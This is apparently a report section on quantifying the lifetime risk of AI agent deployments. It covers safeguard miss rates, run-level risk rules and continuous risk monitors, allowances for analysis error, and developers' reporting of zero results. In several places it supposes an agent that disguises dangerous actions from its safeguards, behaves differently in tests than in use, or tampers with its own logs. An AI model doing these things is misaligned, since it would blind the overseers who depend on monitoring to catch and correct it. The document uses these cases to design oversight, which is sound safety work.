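Suppose a system has two safeguards, and each one's miss rate rises from 1% to 10%. If they fail independently, failures become 100 times as frequent, but the share of dangerous actions they stop falls only from 99.99% to 99%. A count of blocked actions would not show the change. The developers could detect it by regularly testing each safeguard on known dangerous actions and counting the misses.

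An agent that learns to hide its dangerous actions would be even worse, because the count of blocked actions would fall as the danger rose. A sudden drop in the count therefore also deserves investigation.

### An allowance for drift in tool-using agents

An agent can go wrong long before its final answer, for example by retrieving the wrong document or trusting a faulty tool. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore propose a rule that judges the whole run and decides whether to let the result through. The developers supply a target risk and a set of past runs. Each step of a past run has a risk score from the time and a verdict from a later audit. The rule combines the scores for a run's k steps:

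run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

If the run score is above a cutoff, the system retries, declines to answer or asks a human. From n past runs, the developers choose the highest cutoff for which

(failed runs let through + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

On average, the chance that the next run fails and still gets through is guaranteed to be no higher than the target. This guarantee requires the past and future runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their probabilities. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way.

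Because of the "+ 1", 30,000 past runs can't support a target below about 1 in 30,000. The method can control fairly common errors, but it can't establish the example's failure rate of one in 100 million.

Drift makes old and new runs no longer exchangeable. The extended version gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, and raises the guaranteed limit to

target + L × W

W is the distance between the current runs and the weighted past runs, and L is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance. The key assumption is that runs with similar measurements have similar risks. If the measurements don't register a new kind of tool failure, W stays small while the risk rises. The developers also have to estimate L from past runs.

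Weighting reduces the effective number of past runs, so the rule has to lower its cutoff. In the most realistic test, the effective number was about 321. With 100 possible cutoffs and 95% confidence, that would require a margin of 11 percentage points, which is more than the 8% target.

The agent in that test searched public text passages and called a simple counting tool, without a commercial language model. After Opoku and Banahene made the tasks harder, 35.5% of all runs were failures that got through a rule based only on final answers. Scoring whole runs reduced this to 22.9%, and adding the drift adjustment reduced it to 5.5%, below the target. But the full rule intervened in 86.4% of runs. Because the paper measures risk as a share of all runs, including those stopped by the rule, about 40% of the results that users received from the remaining 13.6% came from failed runs.

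In a separate check on simulated runs, the typical allowance for drift was 67.5 percentage points, on top of a target of 8%. The rule let failures through in 0.3% of cases but intervened in 97.7% of runs. Opoku and Banahene treat the allowance as a warning that the old data no longer fit, which seems the right way to use it.

### CENTRY's hidden risk state

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes estimating a deployed system's risk continuously from its behaviour. The estimate uses everything the system receives and does, the operator's past interventions, and initial beliefs about how risky the system's data, hardware and model are. *CENTRY* represents the system by a hidden state with a fast-changing part for ordinary interaction and three slow-changing parts for the risks from data, hardware and model.

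At each step, CENTRY predicts the next interaction, measures how improbable the actual one was and updates its estimate of the hidden state. If an estimated risk gets too close to its budget, it intervenes, for example by switching off a tool, substituting a safer model or requiring human approval.

Its main guarantee comes from the union bound. Let δ be the allowed probability that any of the three risks exceeds its budget during the next T steps. That makes 3T chances to go over, so CENTRY can give each an equal share:

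δ ÷ (3T)

For monthly steps over five years and a total of 1%, each share is 0.01 ÷ 180, or 1 in 18,000. If CENTRY can always find an intervention that keeps every estimated probability below its share, and the estimates are accurate, the chance of staying within all the budgets for five years is at least 99%.

The whole argument depends on the accuracy of the estimates. The share must also cover any error in them, so the developers would need to know that a probability of about 1 in 18,000 is right. By the rule of three, checking that directly would take about 54,000 comparable months in which no risk exceeded its budget. Someone would also have to observe the true risks, which are hidden in CENTRY.

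A system can also fail while staying within budget, because a budget only limits the expected harm at each step. If the only harm is a failure, and the budgets together allow a 0.1% chance of one each month, the lifetime bound over 60 months is 1% for exceeding a budget plus 60 × 0.1% for failures within budget, or 7%.

Banerjee and Raju also derive limits on false alarms and on the average delay before CENTRY detects a lasting change. But the delay result assumes that CENTRY has accurate information about the new conditions and uses it correctly from the moment they begin, and a monitor has to discover much of that information. They support the model with proofs and an example, and state that operators must establish the assumptions for each deployment. For now, CENTRY is better suited to organising a monitoring programme than to calculating a lifetime bound.

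### Rules for revising the bound

Before release, developers should write down the total risk they will accept, the events they will count, the alarm thresholds and who can shut the system down. Choosing a threshold after seeing the data would bring back the problem of repeated looks. For harms too severe to price, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend a fixed limit on their probability, which no gain in usefulness can justify exceeding. They add that the limit should hold for each affected group, because an average can hide a group that faces much more risk.

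The bound should widen when the evidence for it weakens, even if nothing has gone wrong. The evidence weakens when customers bring tasks that the tests barely covered, or when only a few past runs still resemble current ones. Suppose the example agent has completed two of its five years, and a review of its new tasks raises the limit on dangerous actions from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500. The risk bound for the remaining three million tasks then rises from 3% to 11%.

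If the remaining risk is more than the developers agreed to accept, they should limit the system's exposure. With a failure rate four times as high, they can keep the remaining risk at 3% by stopping after 750,000 more tasks instead of three million. They should not start a new risk allowance each year, because five yearly allowances of 5% could add up to nearly 25% over the deployment.

Developers should **discard old data** when the system has changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that after a change of regime, developers may have to suspend their old guarantees and rebuild them. For changes known in advance, such as a new model version, Abbas and colleagues suggest giving both versions the same fixed set of requests and counting how often their decisions differ, such as when one answers and the other asks a human. This count misses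 cases where both versions answer but the answer changes from safe to dangerous, so developers also need to check the content of the answers.

After an alarm, developers should measure the new rate of dangerous actions with fresh tests. The tasks that set off the alarm would give too high an estimate, because the detector singled them out for containing so many dangerous actions. Developers should also keep a bad month in the record unless they have separate evidence that the system has changed since then.

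Developers should **stop the system** if keeping it running during the investigation would use up too much of the remaining risk. After a tenfold jump, the example agent's failure rate is about one in 10 million tasks. A month at full speed adds a 0.8% risk, more than a quarter of the 3% left after two years. If the agent handled only one task in 20 during that month, it would add about 0.04%, which the developers might accept.

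This calculation needs a credible upper limit on the new failure rate. If a safeguard has stopped working for an unknown reason, or the agent has tampered with its own logs, the developers have no such limit and should shut the system down immediately. Before restarting it, they need test results that support a failure rate low enough to keep the risk from the remaining tasks within the amount still allowed.

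## Errors and omissions in the risk analysis

Developers who recalculate a lifetime bound every week may repeat the same mistake each time. The example deployment's 4.9% bound holds only if its fault tree includes every important cause of failure, its assumptions are true and its arithmetic is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a risk estimate should also allow for the chance that the analysis behind it is wrong.

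### The argument-failure formula

A calculated risk is the probability of a failure if the analysis is sound. The full probability has a second part:

P(failure) = P(sound) × P(failure if sound) + P(wrong) × P(failure if wrong)

Suppose that analysts calculate a lifetime risk of one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is wrong, and the risk is 10% if it is. Then

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000101

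or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, so refining the original calculation would hardly help. If a failure did happen, there would be a 99% chance that the analysis had been wrong.

For the example deployment, let "wrong" mean that the bound of 4.9% (4.88% before rounding) is too low. If there is a 5% chance of that, and the risk is then 50%,

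0.95 × 4.88% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.1%

This 5% is separate from the 5% behind the 95% confidence level, which covers only bad luck in the tests. The increase is modest because 4.9% is already a substantial risk. But the second part alone contributes 2.5%, and would even if the agent passed a billion test tasks. To claim a lifetime risk of 1%, the developers would have to reduce their doubts about the analysis.

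### Kinds of error and their frequency

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplies some of that heat.

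An AI risk analysis could go wrong in the same ways. Someone might enter a miss rate of 0.1% as 0.01%, or draw a fault tree that omits a weakness shared by both safeguards. If the agent can tell tests from real use, a more fundamental error would be to assume that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.

There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other fields. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that leading journals give. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Many of these errors would not change a paper's conclusion,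 but some serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. Physicists once put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

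Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody could have observed an Earth that had not survived. Their corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the analysis is wrong.

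### Are the added numbers guesses?

The 5% and the 50% are guesses, but leaving the second part out amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is harder to defend than most other guesses. An obvious objection is that adding guesses to a careful calculation makes it worse. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available, but reply that even crude ones can change the conclusion.

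*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about AI by comparing AI risk decisions with the Challenger launch, where the engineers who warned against launching had no large trials to draw on either. When people have to make a decision, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough expert judgements. This is a good reason to use some number but doesn't support any particular one, so the developers in the example should try several.

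| Chance that the analysis is wrong | 10% risk if wrong | 50% risk if wrong | Certain failure if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 14% | 24% |

If a regulator would accept any risk below 10%, only the two highest figures would change the decision, so the developers can focus on whether a 20% chance of error is realistic. They also have some evidence of how high the risk would be if the analysis is wrong. The lifetime risk is 42% if the safeguards share a tenth of their misses, and 93% if the three changes described earlier all happen after two years. A lifetime risk of 50% is a reasonable estimate for errors of that size.

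Errors can also make an estimate too high. This hardly matters for a calculated risk of one in a billion, because almost any other value would be higher. It matters more for a risk near 5%, where a best estimate should account for errors in both directions. An upper bound remains true even if the analyst ignores errors that make it too high.

Another worry is that the argument would apply even to harmless acts, since nobody can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism links dropping a pencil to disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. In their main example, they raise a calculated risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong should still put the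 risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

### Independent analyses

A second analysis can reduce the doubt if it reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. It argued that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced charged ones without causing harm. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would still rule out black holes that grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

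Suppose a second team analyses the example deployment and also has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the two teams' errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.25%, and the lifetime risk falls from 7.1% to 5.0%. If they share a tenth of their errors, the beta-factor model gives a 0.7% chance that both are wrong and a risk of 5.2%. Two teams can easily share errors by trusting the same test results or overlooking the same kind of attack. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team argue that the system is dangerous, then having the teams criticise each other's work over several rounds.

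### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Past predictions can show how often engineers get risk estimates badly wrong. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. Even someone who had initially put the chance that the analysis was wrong at only 1 in 1,000 should then have concluded that it was probably wrong.

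Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, makes the same comparison for nuclear power, using the battery as a side example. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and eight had suffered core damage: three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany.

| | One core-damage accident per |
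|---|---|
| Predicted for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, India | 10 million reactor-years |
| Predicted for Westinghouse's AP1000 | 2 million |
| Predicted for Areva's EPR | 1.4 million |
| Predicted for current American plants, on average | about 20,000 |
| Observed worldwide, counting Fukushima as one accident | 2,541 |
| Observed worldwide, counting Fukushima as three | 1,906 |

The EPR's rate implies 0.01 expected accidents over the world's 15,247 reactor-years. The American average rate, which the NRC takes from plants' recent risk assessments, implies 0.8.

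Raju also doubts the lowest predictions because foreign companies hoping to sell reactors to India refused to accept even a small, capped liability. At one accident per 10 million reactor-years, even a $200 billion disaster, the cost some estimates give for Fukushima, would have an expected cost of only $20,000 per reactor per year. Their refusal is weaker evidence than the accident record, because a company may refuse to risk a loss that would bankrupt it, however unlikely that loss is.

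### One accident or three

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because the rate is per reactor-year, and all three reactors contributed their years of operation to the total. Benjamin and colleagues, in their work for NASA, count it as one because a single event set it off.

When one tsunami melts three reactor cores, an analyst predicting the number of core melts should count three. For a lifetime bound on the chance of *any* accident, it is better to count one, because only one deployment period ends in disaster. Counting one is also safer when testing a prediction statistically, since treating the three meltdowns as independent exaggerates the evidence.

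The definition of core damage matters at least as much. Benjamin and colleagues include only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which gives about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* uses a broader definition and finds ten accidents in about 19,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,900. This is almost the same as Raju's higher rate, even though the article counts Fukushima only once.

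### Old plants and new ones

The main defence of the predictions is that old accidents are poor evidence about present plants. In *Beware of the Assumptions*, Apostolakis (2014), then an NRC commissioner, compares the accident record with the assassinations of American presidents. Assassins killed four presidents in 211 years, a risk of 1.9% a year and 48 times that of a firefighter. But modern presidents are far better protected than Lincoln was, so that figure doesn't apply to them. Reactors have changed too. American regulators required better equipment and operator training after Three Mile Island, and preparations for extreme natural events after Fukushima.

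The order of events matters for the same reason. Apostolakis imagines an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. The average failure rate is 1 in 5 whether the first or the last mission failed, but the record is more reassuring if the failure came first.

The American accident record alone doesn't contradict American predictions. The United States had one core-damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years. At the average rate predicted for current plants, the chance of at least one in that time would have been about 17%.

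Raju tried to allow for improvement by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience. He still found less than a one in 10 billion chance that the EPR's true core-damage rate is as low as the one per 1.4 million reactor-years its maker claims. However, he assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer. With eight accidents on record, even that much improvement would leave a present rate of about one per 24,000 reactor-years. The assumption therefore accounts for much of his confidence in rejecting the maker's figure.

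Dismissing the old accidents completely would be rash. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, people in other countries commonly respond to an accident by pointing out that they build or operate their reactors differently. That would have been true before Fukushima too, and the repairs made after Chernobyl did not protect against a tsunami. The NRC rejects worldwide averages as a basis for regulating a particular plant, but accepts that a large gap between those averages and the models' predictions is a reason to re-examine the models.

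The accident record rules out a rate of one in a million per reactor-year for the reactors of the past half-century, but it does not settle the rate for new designs. Direct evidence for such a low rate would require 3 million reactor-years without an accident, which would take the world's roughly 450 reactors nearly 7,000 years to accumulate.

### Early flights of new rockets

Rockets provide more data because they fail more often. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among families with at least five launches, 28% of their first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches in the study.

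Experience with other rockets helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers only American developers that had already launched successfully at least five times. Of 151 first and second flights of their new rockets, 15 failed. Many of these rockets were existing designs with a major change, such as a new engine.

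For a hypothetical new rocket with more engines than average, Cross and Vesely put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 7. After ten flights without a failure, their estimate falls to 1 in 75. Ordinary risk assessments leave out this early risk because they describe a mature rocket, whose builders have already found and corrected most design and installation errors.

To correct for this, they combine two estimates:

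p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

Here p₀ is the risk from the ordinary assessment, pₑ is the historical risk of early flights, and f is the weight given to early failures. The weight f is 1 for an untried part and falls towards 0 as the part is shown to be reliable. With invented values of 1 in 100 for p₀ and one half for f, and with pₑ at 0.134, the risk is 7.2%, or about 1 in 14. The formula has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula, but pₑ comes from actual launches, so the analyst has to judge only f.

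### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024), a training document, includes unknown and underappreciated risks in a project's total risk. An underappreciated risk is one that engineers know about but consider much less likely than it is. For example, engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the booster seals could fail in the cold.

Benjamin and colleagues propose multiplying the calculated risk by a factor that covers both kinds. They estimated it for the Shuttle in three steps:

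1. Calculate the risk of an early flight with NASA's final model, which includes what both accidents revealed.
2. Recalculate it with the causes of those accidents reduced to the low probabilities that NASA assigned after its repairs. This approximates what a good analyst would have found before the accidents.
3. Divide the first result by the second.

Just before Challenger's last flight, the factor was about 5. Most older rockets never had a full risk assessment, so the researchers inferred the factor from how failure rates fell over time, and got about 3 for the American Atlas and 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family. For reactors, they compared the *Reactor Safety Study*'s prediction with later accidents and got between 4 and 10.

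The table gives their suggested multipliers and applies each to the example deployment's 0.05 expected failures.

| System | Multiplier | Lifetime risk in the example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, and the failure rate has levelled off | 1 | 4.9% |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | 2 | 9.5% |
| New technology, significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | 3 | 14% |
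| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | 5 | 22% |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety comes well behind cost or schedule | up to 10 | up to 39% |

The multiplier also rises when the connections between parts are complicated or when the management hierarchy discourages engineers from speaking up. Reusing proven technology lowers it. The American Delta rocket had few early surprises because its builders started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

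These multipliers may be too low, because accidents are the main source of information about unknown risks. The Shuttle's factor of 5 includes the dangers that destroyed Challenger and Columbia, but both calculations omit any danger that nobody recognised and that never caused an accident.

Multiplying the known risk to estimate the total also assumes that known and unknown risks rise and fall together. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the inspections NASA introduced after the loss of Columbia. Photographing the Shuttle in orbit could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids as well as from foam. But they acknowledge that a narrow repair doesn't have this wider benefit. Suppose a system has a known risk of 1% and an unknown risk of 4%, so the multiplier is 5. If engineers halve the known risk with a narrow repair, the multiplier gives a new total of 2.5%, but the true total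 is 4.5%. AI developers could overestimate the benefit of training a model to refuse one particular attack in the same way.

### A multiplier for AI systems

Several of the conditions that raise NASA's multiplier apply to AI agents. The technology is new, and developers keep extending it to tasks they have little experience with. An agent works with websites and programs that its developers didn't design, and separate companies may supply the model, the tools and the safeguards. Companies that release several versions a year are probably under considerable time pressure. They differ in whether they put safety ahead of schedule, and outsiders can't easily tell which ones do. A multiplier of 5 would therefore be a natural starting point.

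AI developers can test the complete system thousands of times, which would be far too expensive with a rocket. They also often build a new model from an earlier one, much as the builders of the Delta rocket started from the Thor missile, though further training can change the model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

NASA's threshold of 125 uses isn't suitable for the example agent, which completes that many tasks in little more than an hour. For rockets that fail about once in 100 launches, 125 flights are informative, but 125 tasks provide almost no information about a failure rate of one in 100 million.

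Analysts can also count the same doubt twice. NASA's multiplier corrects a total that analysts built from a list of known dangers. In the example, the limit of 1 dangerous action in 10,000 tasks comes from testing the whole agent, so it already covers unlisted causes that the tests could have triggered. It doesn't cover shared weaknesses in the safeguards, tasks unlike those in the tests, or later changes. The developers should allow for those gaps with either a multiplier or the argument-failure formula. Using both for the same gap would exaggerate the risk.

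To estimate a multiplier for AI, researchers would need a record of many predictions made before release and what happened afterwards. Nobody appears to have published one for AI agents. The closest substitute may be the experiments on forecasting rare answers from language models, where forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer were wrong by a factor of 20 on average. Those forecasts concerned single answers under controlled conditions, so they can't give the multiplier for an agent behind safeguards.

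Developers could start a record of their predictions with events common enough to count. Before each release, they would predict how many dangerous actions the safeguards will block in the first month, then publish the prediction and the result. If the total over 20 releases were four times the predicted total, they would have grounds for a multiplier of 4 on that part of the calculation. Predictions of how often both safeguards miss a planted dangerous action would test another part. Rare failures may still have causes that never show up in the common events, so accurate predictions of blocked actions would not justify removing the allowance.

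## How AI risk assessments state probabilities

The example deployment's lifetime bound comes from 30,000 tests, two miss rates and a list of assumptions. People who assess the harm that AI might do to society usually have less evidence, because the catastrophes they consider haven't happened and records of near misses are poor. They rely more on judgement, and they state their results in several forms.

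| Method | What it produces | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime bound | An upper limit on the chance of at least one failure | Test records and stated assumptions |
| Adapted nuclear-style assessment | A risk level from 0 to 9 | Assessors' estimates of likelihood and severity, in broad bands |
| Scenario model | Expected damage per year, with a range | Experts' estimates for each step of an attack |
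| Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) | The chance of crossing a danger threshold | Estimates of how each factor affects the others |
| Forecast | The chance of a catastrophe by a given date | Forecasters' judgement and past accuracy |

### Bands of likelihood and severity

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the event trees and fault trees of nuclear risk assessment but replaces exact probabilities with bands. Assessors work through a list of the system's abilities, its knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what would become possible if it alone were as advanced as it plausibly could be, then trace the steps from there to a harm.

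They then assign the harm to one of six severity levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths. They also estimate the harm's probability over a stated period, such as one year or five, using nine likelihood levels that are mostly a factor of ten wide. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are some of its entries:

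| Chance over the period | At least 1 death | At least 700 deaths | At least 500 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Bands let assessors compare very different harms without claiming precision they don't have, but bands can hide large differences. Suppose a failure in the example deployment would do $10 million of damage. The lifetime risk is 4.9% if the safeguards fail independently and 42% if they share a tenth of their misses, yet both figures give a risk level of 4.

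The uncertainty also grows when assessors multiply bands. If a harm requires three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, its probability could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000, a range that covers three likelihood levels.

A system's overall result is the highest risk level of any scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum because an average would let many minor scenarios dilute a serious one. For a lifetime bound, however, analysts have to add up the scenarios' probabilities. Suppose a system has 100 scenarios, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing at least 700 people. Each scenario has a risk level of 4, so the system also gets a 4. By the union bound, the chance of at least one such disaster could be as high as 5%, which would be level 6. The method also reports how many scenarios fall in each cell of the table, so a reader could notice the problem.

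### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

A scenario model estimates how much damage one kind of misuse does in a year and how much AI adds to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method of this kind that Malcolm Murray and others developed and applied to cyberattacks. In simplified form, the calculation is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

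The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose that 100 groups each attack five times a year, that an attack has four steps which each succeed half the time, and that a successful attack costs $2 million. (All the figures are invented.) Then

100 × 5 × 0.5⁴ × $2 million = $62.5 million

If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attacks per group to ten and the success rate at each step to 60%, the expected damage rises to $389 million. This is a sixfold increase, although no input more than doubles.

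The probabilities for the steps come mostly from experts. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which Murray showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. For each task, he asked how likely attackers would be to complete a particular step if their model could solve that task. Analysts turn such answers into probability distributions and sample from them many times by computer, much as Rasmussen's team did for reactor components. Some analysts have also asked language models to answer as experts.

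Most current models treat these probabilities as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Suppose the experts can't tell whether AI will give attackers a 90% chance at every step or a 10% chance at every step. The average for each step is still 50%, but the average chance of completing all four is

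(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2 = 33%

instead of 6.25%, and the expected damage is five times as high. Estimating such dependencies takes a lot of work, since five inputs make ten pairs and ten inputs make 45.

### Bayesian networks and thresholds

A Bayesian network includes dependencies from the start. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes. For example, the disguised actions discussed earlier could be a single cause with arrows to both safeguards. A miss by the first safeguard would then raise the second's chance of missing the same action from 1% to 10%.

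In an earlier paper, Jackson, Raman and others proposed using such networks to set thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The network would produce the probability that a threat exceeds a level at which regulators require a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network would also include defences, so analysts could calculate how much a new one lowers that probability.

The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The tables also grow quickly. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Where data are scarce, most of these would be expert guesses.

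### Forecasts by experts and AI models

Forecasters can skip the diagram and estimate the probability of the outcome directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports an expert panel's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In May and June 2026, the panel put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

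These figures imply an annual rate. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe until 2050, for a world that has avoided one until 2030, is 0.98 ÷ 0.997, or 98.3%. Spread evenly over 20 years, this gives

−ln(0.983) ÷ 20 = 0.0009

or about 0.09% a year. The institute also asks four leading AI models for forecasts and reports the median, which in September 2026 was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The same calculation gives these annual rates:

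| Period | Experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

The fall after 2050 doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters expect AI to become safer, because reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would be evidence that the risk had been lower all along.

Nobody will know for decades how accurate the AI models' forecasts for 2050 are. An AI model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a factor of five. Their forecasts of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 if AI progressed faster over the next six months than each model's own median forecast. Jackson and colleagues also worry that AI models used in risk assessment would be judging the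 danger of systems like themselves.

These forecasts cover all the AI in the world. A developer can't work out from them how much risk one deployment adds.

### What the law requires

Providers of the most advanced AI models commit to estimating and modeling systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to society, when they sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those methods are. Companies therefore have considerable room to choose whether to state a probability as a number, a band or a word.

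Other rules define harm more exactly than likelihood. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could "plausibly" contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers' safety frameworks mostly use verbal thresholds, such as whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

### What developers report

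When a developer reports that a model never did something dangerous in testing, what that result means depends on the number of tests. Singh's October 2026 audit, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, examined one such claim from each of seven developers. Singh looked for an eighth, from Mistral, but found no suitable document.

Three of the claims included a count. The last column below applies the exact version of the rule of three.

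| Model | Reported result | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | Succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts at one task | 26% of attempts |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Solved 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges | 53% of challenges |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solved 0 of 13 hacking challenges | 21% of challenges |

These limits assume that the attempts or challenges are a random sample, which is doubtful. They also depend on whether attempts or challenges are counted. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, so its four challenges included 120 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the limit would be 2.5% per attempt instead of 53% per challenge.

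The other four claims gave no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini. That could mean no defects in 20 tests, in which case the upper limit on the rate would be 14%, or none in 30,000, in which case it would be 0.01%. It could also mean four defects in 1,000 tests, rounded down. Amazon, xAI and Meta stated their conclusions in words instead of numbers. Meta, for instance, concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic risks.

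Singh chose the earliest suitable claim from each developer, and all seven claims date from 2025. The audit therefore can't show how common missing denominators are, or what developers' later reports contain. A developer that omitted the denominator in one place may have given it elsewhere. Kaur notes that laboratories already have the data to publish upper limits for their zero results.

Even a complete count of this kind measures what a model can do, which is only one input to the probability of harm. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, explains that mature industries also tell decision-makers the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. Its writer, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, knew of no major AI laboratory that had published anything like a concrete estimate.

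### The dispute over numbers

Critics can check a numerical risk estimate more easily than a verbal one. Touzet and colleagues argue that numerical estimates let analysts rank scenarios, find the step where a safeguard would help most and compare predictions with later evidence. Regulators can enforce a limit of 1%, but two companies may reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningful uplift". Jackson and colleagues add that building a model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because analysts must write down their assumptions and can see where evidence is missing.

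A very rough estimate is sometimes enough to make a decision. MIRI's engineer cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would quit if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. Even if the 5% estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 17 times Compton's limit.

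One argument against numerical probabilities is that nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI model might fail, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check an estimate against. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such sparse evidence, since the detail could create a false sense of accuracy. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers but also warn that people give them too much weight, especially when they look precise.

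Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto, who each led one of the methods described above, helped write the workshop paper. They deserve credit for reporting these objections at length, because they had reasons to play them down.

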